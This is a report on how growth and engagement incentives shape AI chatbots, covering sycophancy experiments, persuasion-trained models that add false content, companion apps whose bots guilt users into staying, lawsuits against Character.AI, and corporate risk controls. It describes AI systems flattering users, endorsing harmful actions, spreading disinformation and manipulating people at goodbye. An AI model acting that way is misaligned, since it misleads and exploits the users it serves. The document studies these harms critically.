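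In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when a model is rewarded mainly according to an audience's choices. They trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two messages for every product, candidate or story. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred and explained why.

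El and Zou used two training methods. The simpler one trained the model on the message that most of the audience had chosen. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then compared each trained model with its original version on new material, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made the model no more popular. The last two columns show how many messages contained misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other two tasks).

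| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, usually from a low level. It nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts. One trained model changed the reported death toll of a real bombing from 78 to 80, and another described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Populism in campaign statements also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

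Success and dishonesty didn't always rise together, though. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell. Under the simpler method, Qwen's sales pitches were no more successful than before, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. The paper's abstract makes the connection look tighter than it was because it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, figures that come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 percentage points in sales had 5.7% more misrepresentation, and the version with 14% more misrepresentation gained 5.9 points.

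El and Zou also tested one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to the simulated buyers. A commercial developer would add reward signals for accuracy and safety, which could reduce the increase in false content, but an instruction to be truthful was not enough to prevent it.

### What people like at once and what serves them later

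Flattery is a more serious problem if it influences people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. An online community had judged the person in each dispute to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to their 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and unacceptable.

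After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of people who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical ones. Flattery had much the same effect on people's judgment whether they believed an AI or a human had written the reply.

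In the live chat, participants also rated the flattering model's answers 9% higher in quality and reported 8% more trust in its competence and 9% more in its integrity. They rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Participants often described it as objective or fair, so they may not have realised that it was flattering them.

These differences are between a model that always took the user's side and one that always took the opposite side. Some of the gap may come from the critical model's harshness rather than the other model's flattery, and the experiments can't separate the two. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as support. They also measured intentions right after one conversation, so their conclusion that flattery drives engagement is an inference. HH's daily return rate is more direct evidence, although HH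 differed from the other versions in more than its flattery.

The same team measured how often 11 widely used models side with the user. On 2,000 posts whose writers an online community had judged to be wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The preprint's version of the test forced a choice between two verdicts, so random guessing would have given 50%, which makes this figure less damning. A more worrying result is that when the models took a clear position on harmful actions people described, such as lying about having sent a document, they endorsed 47% of them. Anthropic found lower rates when it ran an automatic classifier on real requests to Claude for personal guidance. Willison quotes its results as 9% of conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

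In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for three weeks to find out what happens after the first good impression. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. They asked those with an AI to have 12 conversations about personal matters, on topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

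People in the sycophantic group felt better after their conversations than people in the neutral group, felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. But their satisfaction with real social life averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They also showed no increase in intellectual humility or in feeling understood by other people, benefits that often follow support from someone close.

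The evidence that flattery did lasting damage is weaker than the evidence that it did no lasting good. The sycophantic and neutral groups differed only slightly in social satisfaction, which the researchers had registered as an exploratory measure, and they spent about the same amount of time with others. They did not differ significantly on three of the study's four main measures. Larger effects may take more than three weeks to appear, or the small ones may fade later.

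In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic model was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. OpenAI's offer of several personalities is therefore a doubtful remedy for sycophancy, since many people will pick the flattering one.

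*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a similar split for models that try to form a relationship with the user, which differs somewhat from flattery. In randomised trials with 3,534 people, enjoyment of such a model and the desire to keep using it diverged over four weeks, which can be a sign of dependence. Moderately relationship-seeking models appealed to people most, but four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

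### Telling value from flattery

Companies have a reasonable defence of engagement metrics. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Developers who ignored how people used a model could easily misjudge its quality. Support can be valuable, and agreement is often correct. Users also objected to HH so loudly that OpenAI withdrew it within days, so obvious flattery can provoke a backlash that companies act on.

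Subtler flattery is harder to tell from real help, but several measurements could separate them, and most are well within a large company's reach.

A company could begin by separating cases where the user is right from those where the user is wrong, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did. Suppose 80% of users who ask for an opinion on their plans have a good plan and 20% have a bad one. The old model gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users with good plans and 40% of users with bad ones, or 56% overall. The new model gets 60% and 70%, or 62% overall. The whole gain comes from users who needed to hear that their plan was bad, yet the overall rate makes the new model look better.

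Companies can also wait before asking users for feedback. A user who liked some advice at first could say a month later whether it worked, whether they regret following it and whether they would want the same kind of answer again. A longer A/B test could compare versions of the product on these answers, on users' satisfaction with life outside the app and on whether they finished what they set out to do. For work tasks, the company could count how often problems stay solved. A person whose software bug is fixed after one message has received better service than someone who needs ten, but may use the product less that day.

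Such a trial would need only about 400 people in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, to detect a difference as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found in social satisfaction. But a three-month trial would delay a release far longer than the A/B test it replaced, unless the company ran it alongside the launch and was willing to withdraw a popular model afterwards.

Expert judgment is faster, though less certain. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts gave separate ratings for whether the advice tried too hard to please and whether they would use the source again. They were also asked to imagine someone following the advice consistently for several months. A company could have its own reviewers do the same for each new version and look for answers that users love but experts expect to turn out badly.

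People's views of their own AI use can also change once they see it as a whole. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 140,000 messages that 52 people had sent to chatbots. The participants underestimated how often they had asked AI to judge or decide personal matters for them. After seeing a report on their behaviour, many were dissatisfied and planned to do it less. The sample was small and participants volunteered their data, but the result suggests that steady use doesn't always reflect a choice people would endorse. In data from a separate study of 1,015 people, the same researchers found that those who had talked to sycophantic or biased models relied on AI more for such judgments and decisions.

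Whatever a company measures, it should keep some of the results out of training. If delayed ratings become a reward signal too, a model may learn to produce answers that people remember fondly, whether or not the advice helped, and the company will lose its independent check. A team that doesn't train the model could hold the withheld results and use them only to decide whether to release it.

Companies probably already have much of the data needed to estimate how much usage and revenue they lose when their models are honest. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) asks whether they have run A/B tests of sycophantic against non-sycophantic behaviour, and what those tests revealed about growth, time spent and paid subscriptions. The HH test partly answers this for OpenAI. The company disclosed that users in the test had liked the model, while four employees told reporters that those users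 were also more likely to come back every day.

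## How growth targets compete with warnings about harm to users

A growth target usually has a number, a deadline and a manager responsible for meeting it. Warnings of harm arrive as complaints, strange emails or lawsuits, often go to different teams, and rarely show how many other users have the same problem.

In March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, the company's leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Sam Altman forwarded them to a few lieutenants, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not signs of psychological distress. Since 2023, the company had tracked how often people used ChatGPT each hour, but it couldn't tell how many of them were in trouble.

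### Character.AI and its youngest users

Character.AI lets people chat with bots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or build their own. The bots often add gestures and facial expressions to their replies, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Two former Google employees launched the company in 2021, and by 2023 investors valued it at $1 billion. People used the bots for companionship and entertainment, so Character.AI was mostly selling time spent with them.

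Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that he had suffered a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Other families also sued, alleging that the platform had given their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. Character.AI agreed to settle five cases in January 2026, including Garcia's, so no court decided whether the product was to blame in those cases.

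Character.AI announced its first limits on sexual conversations with minors on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, on October 29, 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It would first limit them to two hours a day, then lower the limit to zero by November 25. Two US senators had announced plans the day before for a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, called the change "a bold step forward" and hoped it would raise the bar for other companies. Few companies give up eager users before a law forces them to. Still, the November deadline came 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after the first lawsuit.

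Character.AI then offered teenagers "Stories", in which they pick characters and make choices in a plot. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025) reports that safety advocates were unconvinced. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports. The state's attorney general objected that the company had removed only one feature and left minors on the platform. A story with set choices leaves a bot much less room to respond badly to a child in despair, but it still gives the child a reason to keep using the platform.

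Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but its court filings indicate that lawsuits and safety rules did not ruin a healthy business. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from a declaration by the company's new chief executive. Computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By 2026 the company had cut computing to about $7 million a month, still more than its best month's revenue. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable without them.

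Character.AI was losing money when it cut off its youngest users, and it hasn't published what this cost. State attorneys general count 2.1 million minors' accounts among more than 21 million US accounts, or about a tenth. Minors' share of the app's use may have been higher or lower than that.

Forty-two attorneys general tried to stop Character.AI from selling its users' data. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company replied that the buyer would run the platform, not trade in data, and would receive no accounts or data from users under 18. A company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors won the auction with a bid of just over $32 million, and a court will consider the sale on December 7 and 8. The buyer has promised to maintain the platform's safety standards, but it will need to earn more from the remaining users than Character.AI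 did.

### The rules Meta's reviewers approved

Meta staff who should have warned about harm to users had approved rules that let its chatbots have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (August 2025) revealed the rules in an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. It did prohibit describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

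According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Because of that approval, a contractor who marked a bot's flirtation with a 14-year-old as unacceptable would have been misapplying the company's standards.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the examples were wrong and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and that the company should never have allowed such conversations. He admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on them inconsistently. Meta removed the passages on flirting with children but had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version.

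Meta changed the rules shortly before Reuters made them public, after Reuters sent it questions. Senator Markey's office complained that Meta acted only when the rules became public. That timing is slightly off, but the criticism holds because a journalist prompted the change. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta then added rules for teenagers' chatbot use. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

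Horwitz's report is stronger evidence that internal approval can fail than that the pursuit of growth caused the failure. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and has an obvious interest in chatbots that people enjoy talking to, but the report doesn't trace the rules to a growth target or explain why the reviewers approved them.

### OpenAI's 5% target

Warnings prevailed in one early case at OpenAI. In 2020, the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued over whether to keep Replika as a customer. The two companies eventually parted, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. OpenAI probably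 lost little by heeding the warning, since Replika was one customer and OpenAI had no mass-market product of its own. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 replaced the more flattering GPT-4o, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in his message, Turley described the greatest competitive pressure OpenAI had ever faced and warned that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end.

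OpenAI then declared a "code red" in December. According to Fortune, Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, while visits to ChatGPT's website fell in November. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, defended the code red to Fortune as a way to focus a company with too many projects. According to a news report that Low (2025) reposted, Altman believes that OpenAI had dealt with the worst aspects of an earlier approach that had greatly increased use. One person who had worked on the model recalled a "'wow' bump" in daily users.

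Growth figures are a poor measure of harm, as OpenAI's own estimates show. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to about 560,000 people. Another 0.15%, or 1.2 million, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If all 560,000 people in the first group had stopped using ChatGPT, the number of users would have fallen by only 0.07%, about a seventieth of the growth target. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

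People in difficulty may also use the product more. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those with the worst mental and social outcomes were the heaviest users. The study doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a company that measures success by usage will count some of the people who are doing worst among its best customers.

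OpenAI has built safeguards that work against its engagement figures. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions, and the company searches conversations for mentions of suicide and can alert parents if a child seems to be planning self-harm. Several of these measures followed an August 2025 lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis line to him but had also discouraged him from telling his family. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

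OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". In October 2025, Altman wrote that it had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems, and the company planned to let adults have erotic conversations, reversing the policy from the Replika period. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how this might affect users' well-being, but it announced the plan before putting the question to them.

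OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. The month before, it had said that it didn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent, and that it would keep ads away from minors and from conversations about mental health. The claim about time spent is compatible with the 5% goal, which was about how many people opened ChatGPT each day, not how long they stayed. A target for daily users rewards managers for making the chatbot a habit, though it gives them no reason to lengthen conversations.

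Outsiders can't see whether anyone at OpenAI has a target for reducing distress that carries as much weight as a growth target. Georgetown Law has suggested asking AI companies which executive is accountable for harm from sycophancy, and whether that person's pay depends on user growth, revenue per user or daily messages. A company would reveal more about its priorities by answering these questions than by listing its safeguards.

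### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

Pressure to keep users engaged can show up in a single chatbot reply. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps reply when a user tries to leave. Users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and the share passed half among some of the longest conversations. A farewell lets an app detect when it is about to lose a user's attention.

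The researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six apps. They used GPT-4o to simulate a user who exchanged four rounds of messages with the app before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss or carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads at the time |
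|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app the researchers had chosen as a contrast. Including Flourish lowers the share to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. On average, people stayed for another 16 seconds after a neutral reply and 42 to 98 seconds after a manipulative one, depending on the tactic. The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent another 3.6 messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after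 five minutes of conversation as after 15.

Curiosity, not enjoyment, explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while some of the other manipulative replies made people angry enough to answer back. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were also polite to the chatbot, even when it had refused to let them go.

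The experiments show that people can spend more time with a chatbot without enjoying it more, and a company that judges its chatbot by session length would count that extra time as a success. An extra 82 seconds is a small harm, but the participants were paid volunteers in a single session, so the experiments can't show what happens to someone who hears such pleas every night for a year.

Some of these replies may anger users enough to drive them away, which could discourage companies from using them. De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to imagine receiving one of the replies from a fictional company's app. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after one that begged the user not to leave, and 74 after one in which the bot pretended to grab the user's arm. The last two replies also made people more inclined to warn others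 and to think the company deserved to be sued. Some participants in the earlier experiment had complained on Reddit, where one compared the bot to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

But the "one more thing" reply, which kept people longest, was among the tactics they objected to least, and it provoked no significant backlash on any of these measures. Customer anger may therefore push companies from crude manipulation to subtler kinds.

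The study does not establish where the replies come from. Developers may have written instructions that encourage them, or the models may have learned them in training. A company that repeatedly chose the version with the longest sessions could end up with such replies even if no employee proposed them.

### Would subscriptions help?

Ads can bring in money from each extra conversation, while a subscription brings in more only if the user renews. Suppose that 100 extra messages a month cost a company 50 cents in computing. If the user sees ads, the company profits when each message brings in more than half a cent. If the user instead pays $20 a month, the company profits when the extra messages raise the chance of renewal by more than 2.5 percentage points. Subscriptions therefore don't reward long conversations in themselves, but they still reward a company for making its chatbot hard to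 give up.

There is little evidence on how companies respond. In the farewell study, the three apps with ads gave manipulative replies 43% of the time, compared with 29% for Replika and Character.AI, which had paid features but no ads. This is consistent with the suspicion about advertising, but Chai had ads and the lowest share of manipulative replies among the five apps. The apps also differed in their models, characters and users, so comparing five of them can't isolate the effect of ads.

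OpenAI's history is better evidence that subscriptions don't remove the pressure to keep users engaged. The flattering GPT-4o update and the Code Orange both came before ChatGPT carried any advertising. Paying customers can even add to the pressure. Futurism's *What Obsession?* reports that devoted users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and that the company restored the older, more flattering model for paying subscribers.

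Subscriptions may also bring in too little money to replace ads. Character.AI's subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million a month, little more than a quarter of its monthly computing bill in 2025, and the company introduced ads in the middle of that year. A company that launched ads in one country before another could test their effect by comparing how its chatbot's conversations changed in each. If the chatbot's replies to users saying goodbye became more manipulative only where ads appeared, the ads would be the likely cause.

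### What the new rules reach

AI CERTs dates California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, to October 13, 2025, about two weeks before Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main provisions affect the growth incentive in different degrees:

| Provision | Effect on the incentive to increase use |
|---|---|
| Tell users that the chatbot is an AI if they could reasonably think it was human | Adds a warning |
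| Remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break | Adds a warning |
| Maintain and publish a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services | Changes how the product responds in a crisis |
| Take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for known minors | Rules out one way to attract them |
| Report crisis referrals to the state every year, starting in July 2027 | Gives outsiders a measure of distress |
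| Let people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Makes violations more expensive |

None of these provisions limits how a company measures engagement or rewards its staff for increasing it, and a reminder every three hours doesn't prevent a chatbot's plea from keeping someone for another minute and a half. An earlier version of the bill came closer by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to keep companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

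In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from user engagement and how they test for harm to children. The companies included OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI. They must answer, but the orders do not require them to change their products. To impose a penalty, the FTC would have to bring a separate case.

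Existing law could apply to manipulative farewells, in which a chatbot tries to delay a user's goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues argue that these farewells match the FTC's description of "dark patterns", designs that undermine people's ability to choose freely. They also point to the European Union's AI Act, which forbids certain manipulative techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Such harm would be hard to establish for a single delayed goodbye.

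Age limits do more to weaken the incentive, because a company can't meet a growth target with users it isn't allowed to serve. The ban on companion chatbots that the two senators proposed in 2025 would have this effect for minors, if companies could identify them. It would not change the incentive for adults, who were most of the users in OpenAI's growth figures and all of the participants in the farewell experiments.

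A rule covering adults could require a chatbot to let users leave without appealing to them to stay. Regulators could check compliance much as De Freitas and colleagues did, by saying goodbye to each app 200 times and counting the replies meant to keep the user from leaving.

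## What a company's own risk controls can and cannot stop

Internal risk controls are supposed to make a company take warnings of harm as seriously as growth targets. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have used most of these controls for decades, and AI developers have begun to copy some. The controls depend on accurate information, which mostly comes from the people trying to launch the product, and someone has the power to overrule the result of each one.

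| Tool | What it is | Who supplies the information | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk register | A list of known risks, each with a rating, an owner and a planned response | Product and research teams | Managers who approve the ratings |
| Early-warning indicator | A measurement with a limit that triggers a set response | Testing and monitoring teams | Whoever can change the limit |
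| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough | Mostly the team that built the system or its safeguards | Senior executives |
| Three lines of defence | Business units manage their risks, risk staff challenge them, and internal auditors check both | Mostly the business units | The chief executive or the board |
| Risk officer | An executive in charge of controlling risk | Risk staff and business units | The chief executive or the board |
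| Protected channel | A way for staff to report problems without being punished | Any employee | Whoever investigates the report |

### Registers and alarms

The ratings in a risk register influence which risks get money and attention. A common method scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Suppose a chatbot has a 60% chance of causing $1 million in billing errors and a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that costs $10 billion. The errors might score 4 × 2 = 8 and the attack 1 × 5 = 5, so the errors rank higher. But the expected loss is $100 million from the attack and only $600,000 from the errors.

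Estimating probabilities and losses directly would avoid this mistake, but the estimates would still come from people who have a launch deadline to meet. A product manager who lowers a likelihood score from 3 to 2 may save the team a month of testing, and nobody can easily prove that the lower score is wrong. Companies can make scores harder to manipulate by having someone outside the team set them and by recording every change.

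Early-warning indicators leave less room for this because the company chooses the limit before it knows the result. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends pairing a measure of danger, such as the share of difficult hacking tasks a model can complete, with a measure of protection, such as how often attackers get past the model's filters. Once the danger passes its limit, the protection has to meet a matching standard, or the company stops development or deployment.

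In August 2026, OpenAI introduced an alarm whose default response is a pause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), software monitors models during training and testing for behaviour such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

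This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, whereas before a launch it often falls on the testers who want to wait. But false alarms that take longer than half an hour to clear will interrupt expensive work, which gives research managers a reason to ask for a less sensitive alarm.

A company can also remove a limit altogether. xAI, which makes the Grok models, included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its safety framework. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on hacking tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI may have removed them for a reason unrelated to Grok 4's scores, but it did so when they would have begun to matter.

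### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer makes a claim, such as "this model will not give a novice serious help with a biological weapon", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The developer can make three main kinds of argument: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. As models improve, developers can rely less on the first argument and need evidence that safeguards withstand determined attackers or that the model does not tend to cause harm. Such evidence is harder to obtain than a test score.

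A good safety case lets a reviewer see which step of the argument is weakest and question it. The main risk is that the people writing it usually know which conclusion the company wants. Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, had a recently completed safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

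An AI team that writes its safety case in the last week before a launch is similarly tempted to collect evidence for a decision its managers have already made. The company could reduce this temptation by setting the standard of evidence months earlier and paying a second team to write the case against release. It would also have to revise the safety case when users or attackers discover something new. Google DeepMind once promised to do so, but Stelling and colleagues note that a later version of its framework says only that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

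### Three lines that share one source

In the restaurant chain, the branch managers would be the first line of defence, the head office's fire-safety staff the second, and the inspector who reports to the board the third. The arrangement works best when each line can find problems the others missed.

Suppose each of the three lines of defense misses a serious problem 20% of the time. If they work independently, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if they rely on the same test results, and the problem doesn't appear in those results 10% of the time, the chance that all three miss it rises to nearly 11%. A fourth line would lower this by less than one percentage point. Risk staff and auditors therefore need to run some tests of their own, which requires access to the model, computing power and time before the launch.

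Risk staff are especially vulnerable to deadline pressure. They often receive the test results last, and if they ask for another week, everyone can see that they caused the delay. Internal auditors can work to their own schedule, but they may check only whether the company followed its procedures. In one framework that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promises internal audits of compliance but doesn't say whether auditors will judge how well the safeguards work.

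OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does part of the second line's job by reviewing test results and recommending what to do. Under the company's framework, management can decide without the group, but a committee of the board can demand information and reverse management's decisions. The arrangement therefore depends on whether directors hear about a disagreement early enough to act.

### Risk officers and the 2008 crisis

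Banks provide some of the best evidence on whether powerful risk officers make a difference. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large US bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive and was well paid compared with the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and had members with banking experience.

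Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it, smaller losses on their shares' worst days, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses and higher returns on assets in the next. The risk officer's standing seems to matter more than the job title, because others can ignore the same warning from a junior officer.

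Cautious banks may both appoint strong risk officers and make safer loans, so the officers may not be the only reason the loans are safer. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to reduce this problem, but they couldn't assign risk officers to banks at random.

The result may also carry over poorly to AI. A bad loan costs the bank itself money, so a good risk officer protects the shareholders. Much of the harm from an AI model falls on people outside the company, so an officer whose job is to protect the company could approve a release that is profitable but dangerous to outsiders. To prevent that, the board would have to make the officer responsible for harm to outsiders too, and protect the officer's pay and position when a warning reduces sales.

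Anthropic has the closest equivalent among frontier developers, a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves decisions on training and deployment. Stelling and colleagues reviewed a version of its policy under which the officer and the chief executive made the final decision jointly, and couldn't tell whether the officer was supposed to make such decisions or challenge them. The distinction matters because an officer who has approved a release is badly placed to criticise it afterwards.

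### Boeing's inspectors

Boeing's 737 MAX had far more formal safety checks than any AI model, but 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The US House transportation committee published its final report on the aircraft in 2020. Boeing had launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with the Airbus A320neo, which was selling quickly. One of its selling points was that pilots of older 737s wouldn't need expensive simulator training. Boeing had agreed to cut the price for Southwest Airlines by $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed that training.

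The aircraft had new software, MCAS, which could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis still assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing also asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it leave MCAS out of the manuals, where a prominent description might have led regulators to require more training.

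The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid them. Some of them knew about the slow response in the simulator, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing therefore had the information it needed, since it had a test result that contradicted an assumption in its safety analysis, people with a duty to pass that result on, and a survey showing that some of them were afraid. Delegation had an advantage because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the regulator did, but it failed when an honest report would have threatened the promise that was helping to sell the plane.

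Protected reporting channels are supposed to help in this situation, but they need to reach someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. Anthropic's anonymous channel goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In its policy, the company promises to protect employees who report concerns from retaliation and to give them a route to the board if the report is about the officer. Anonymity offers limited protection, though, if only three people in the company could have known the reported fact.

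### What process standards require

Two widely used standards describe how an organisation should manage AI risks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. It groups the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** assign responsibility, set policies and build a culture in which people take risk seriously.
- **Map:** describe what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
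- **Measure:** test and track the risks, with help from people who didn't build the system.
- **Manage:** decide whether to proceed, treat the most important risks and respond to incidents.

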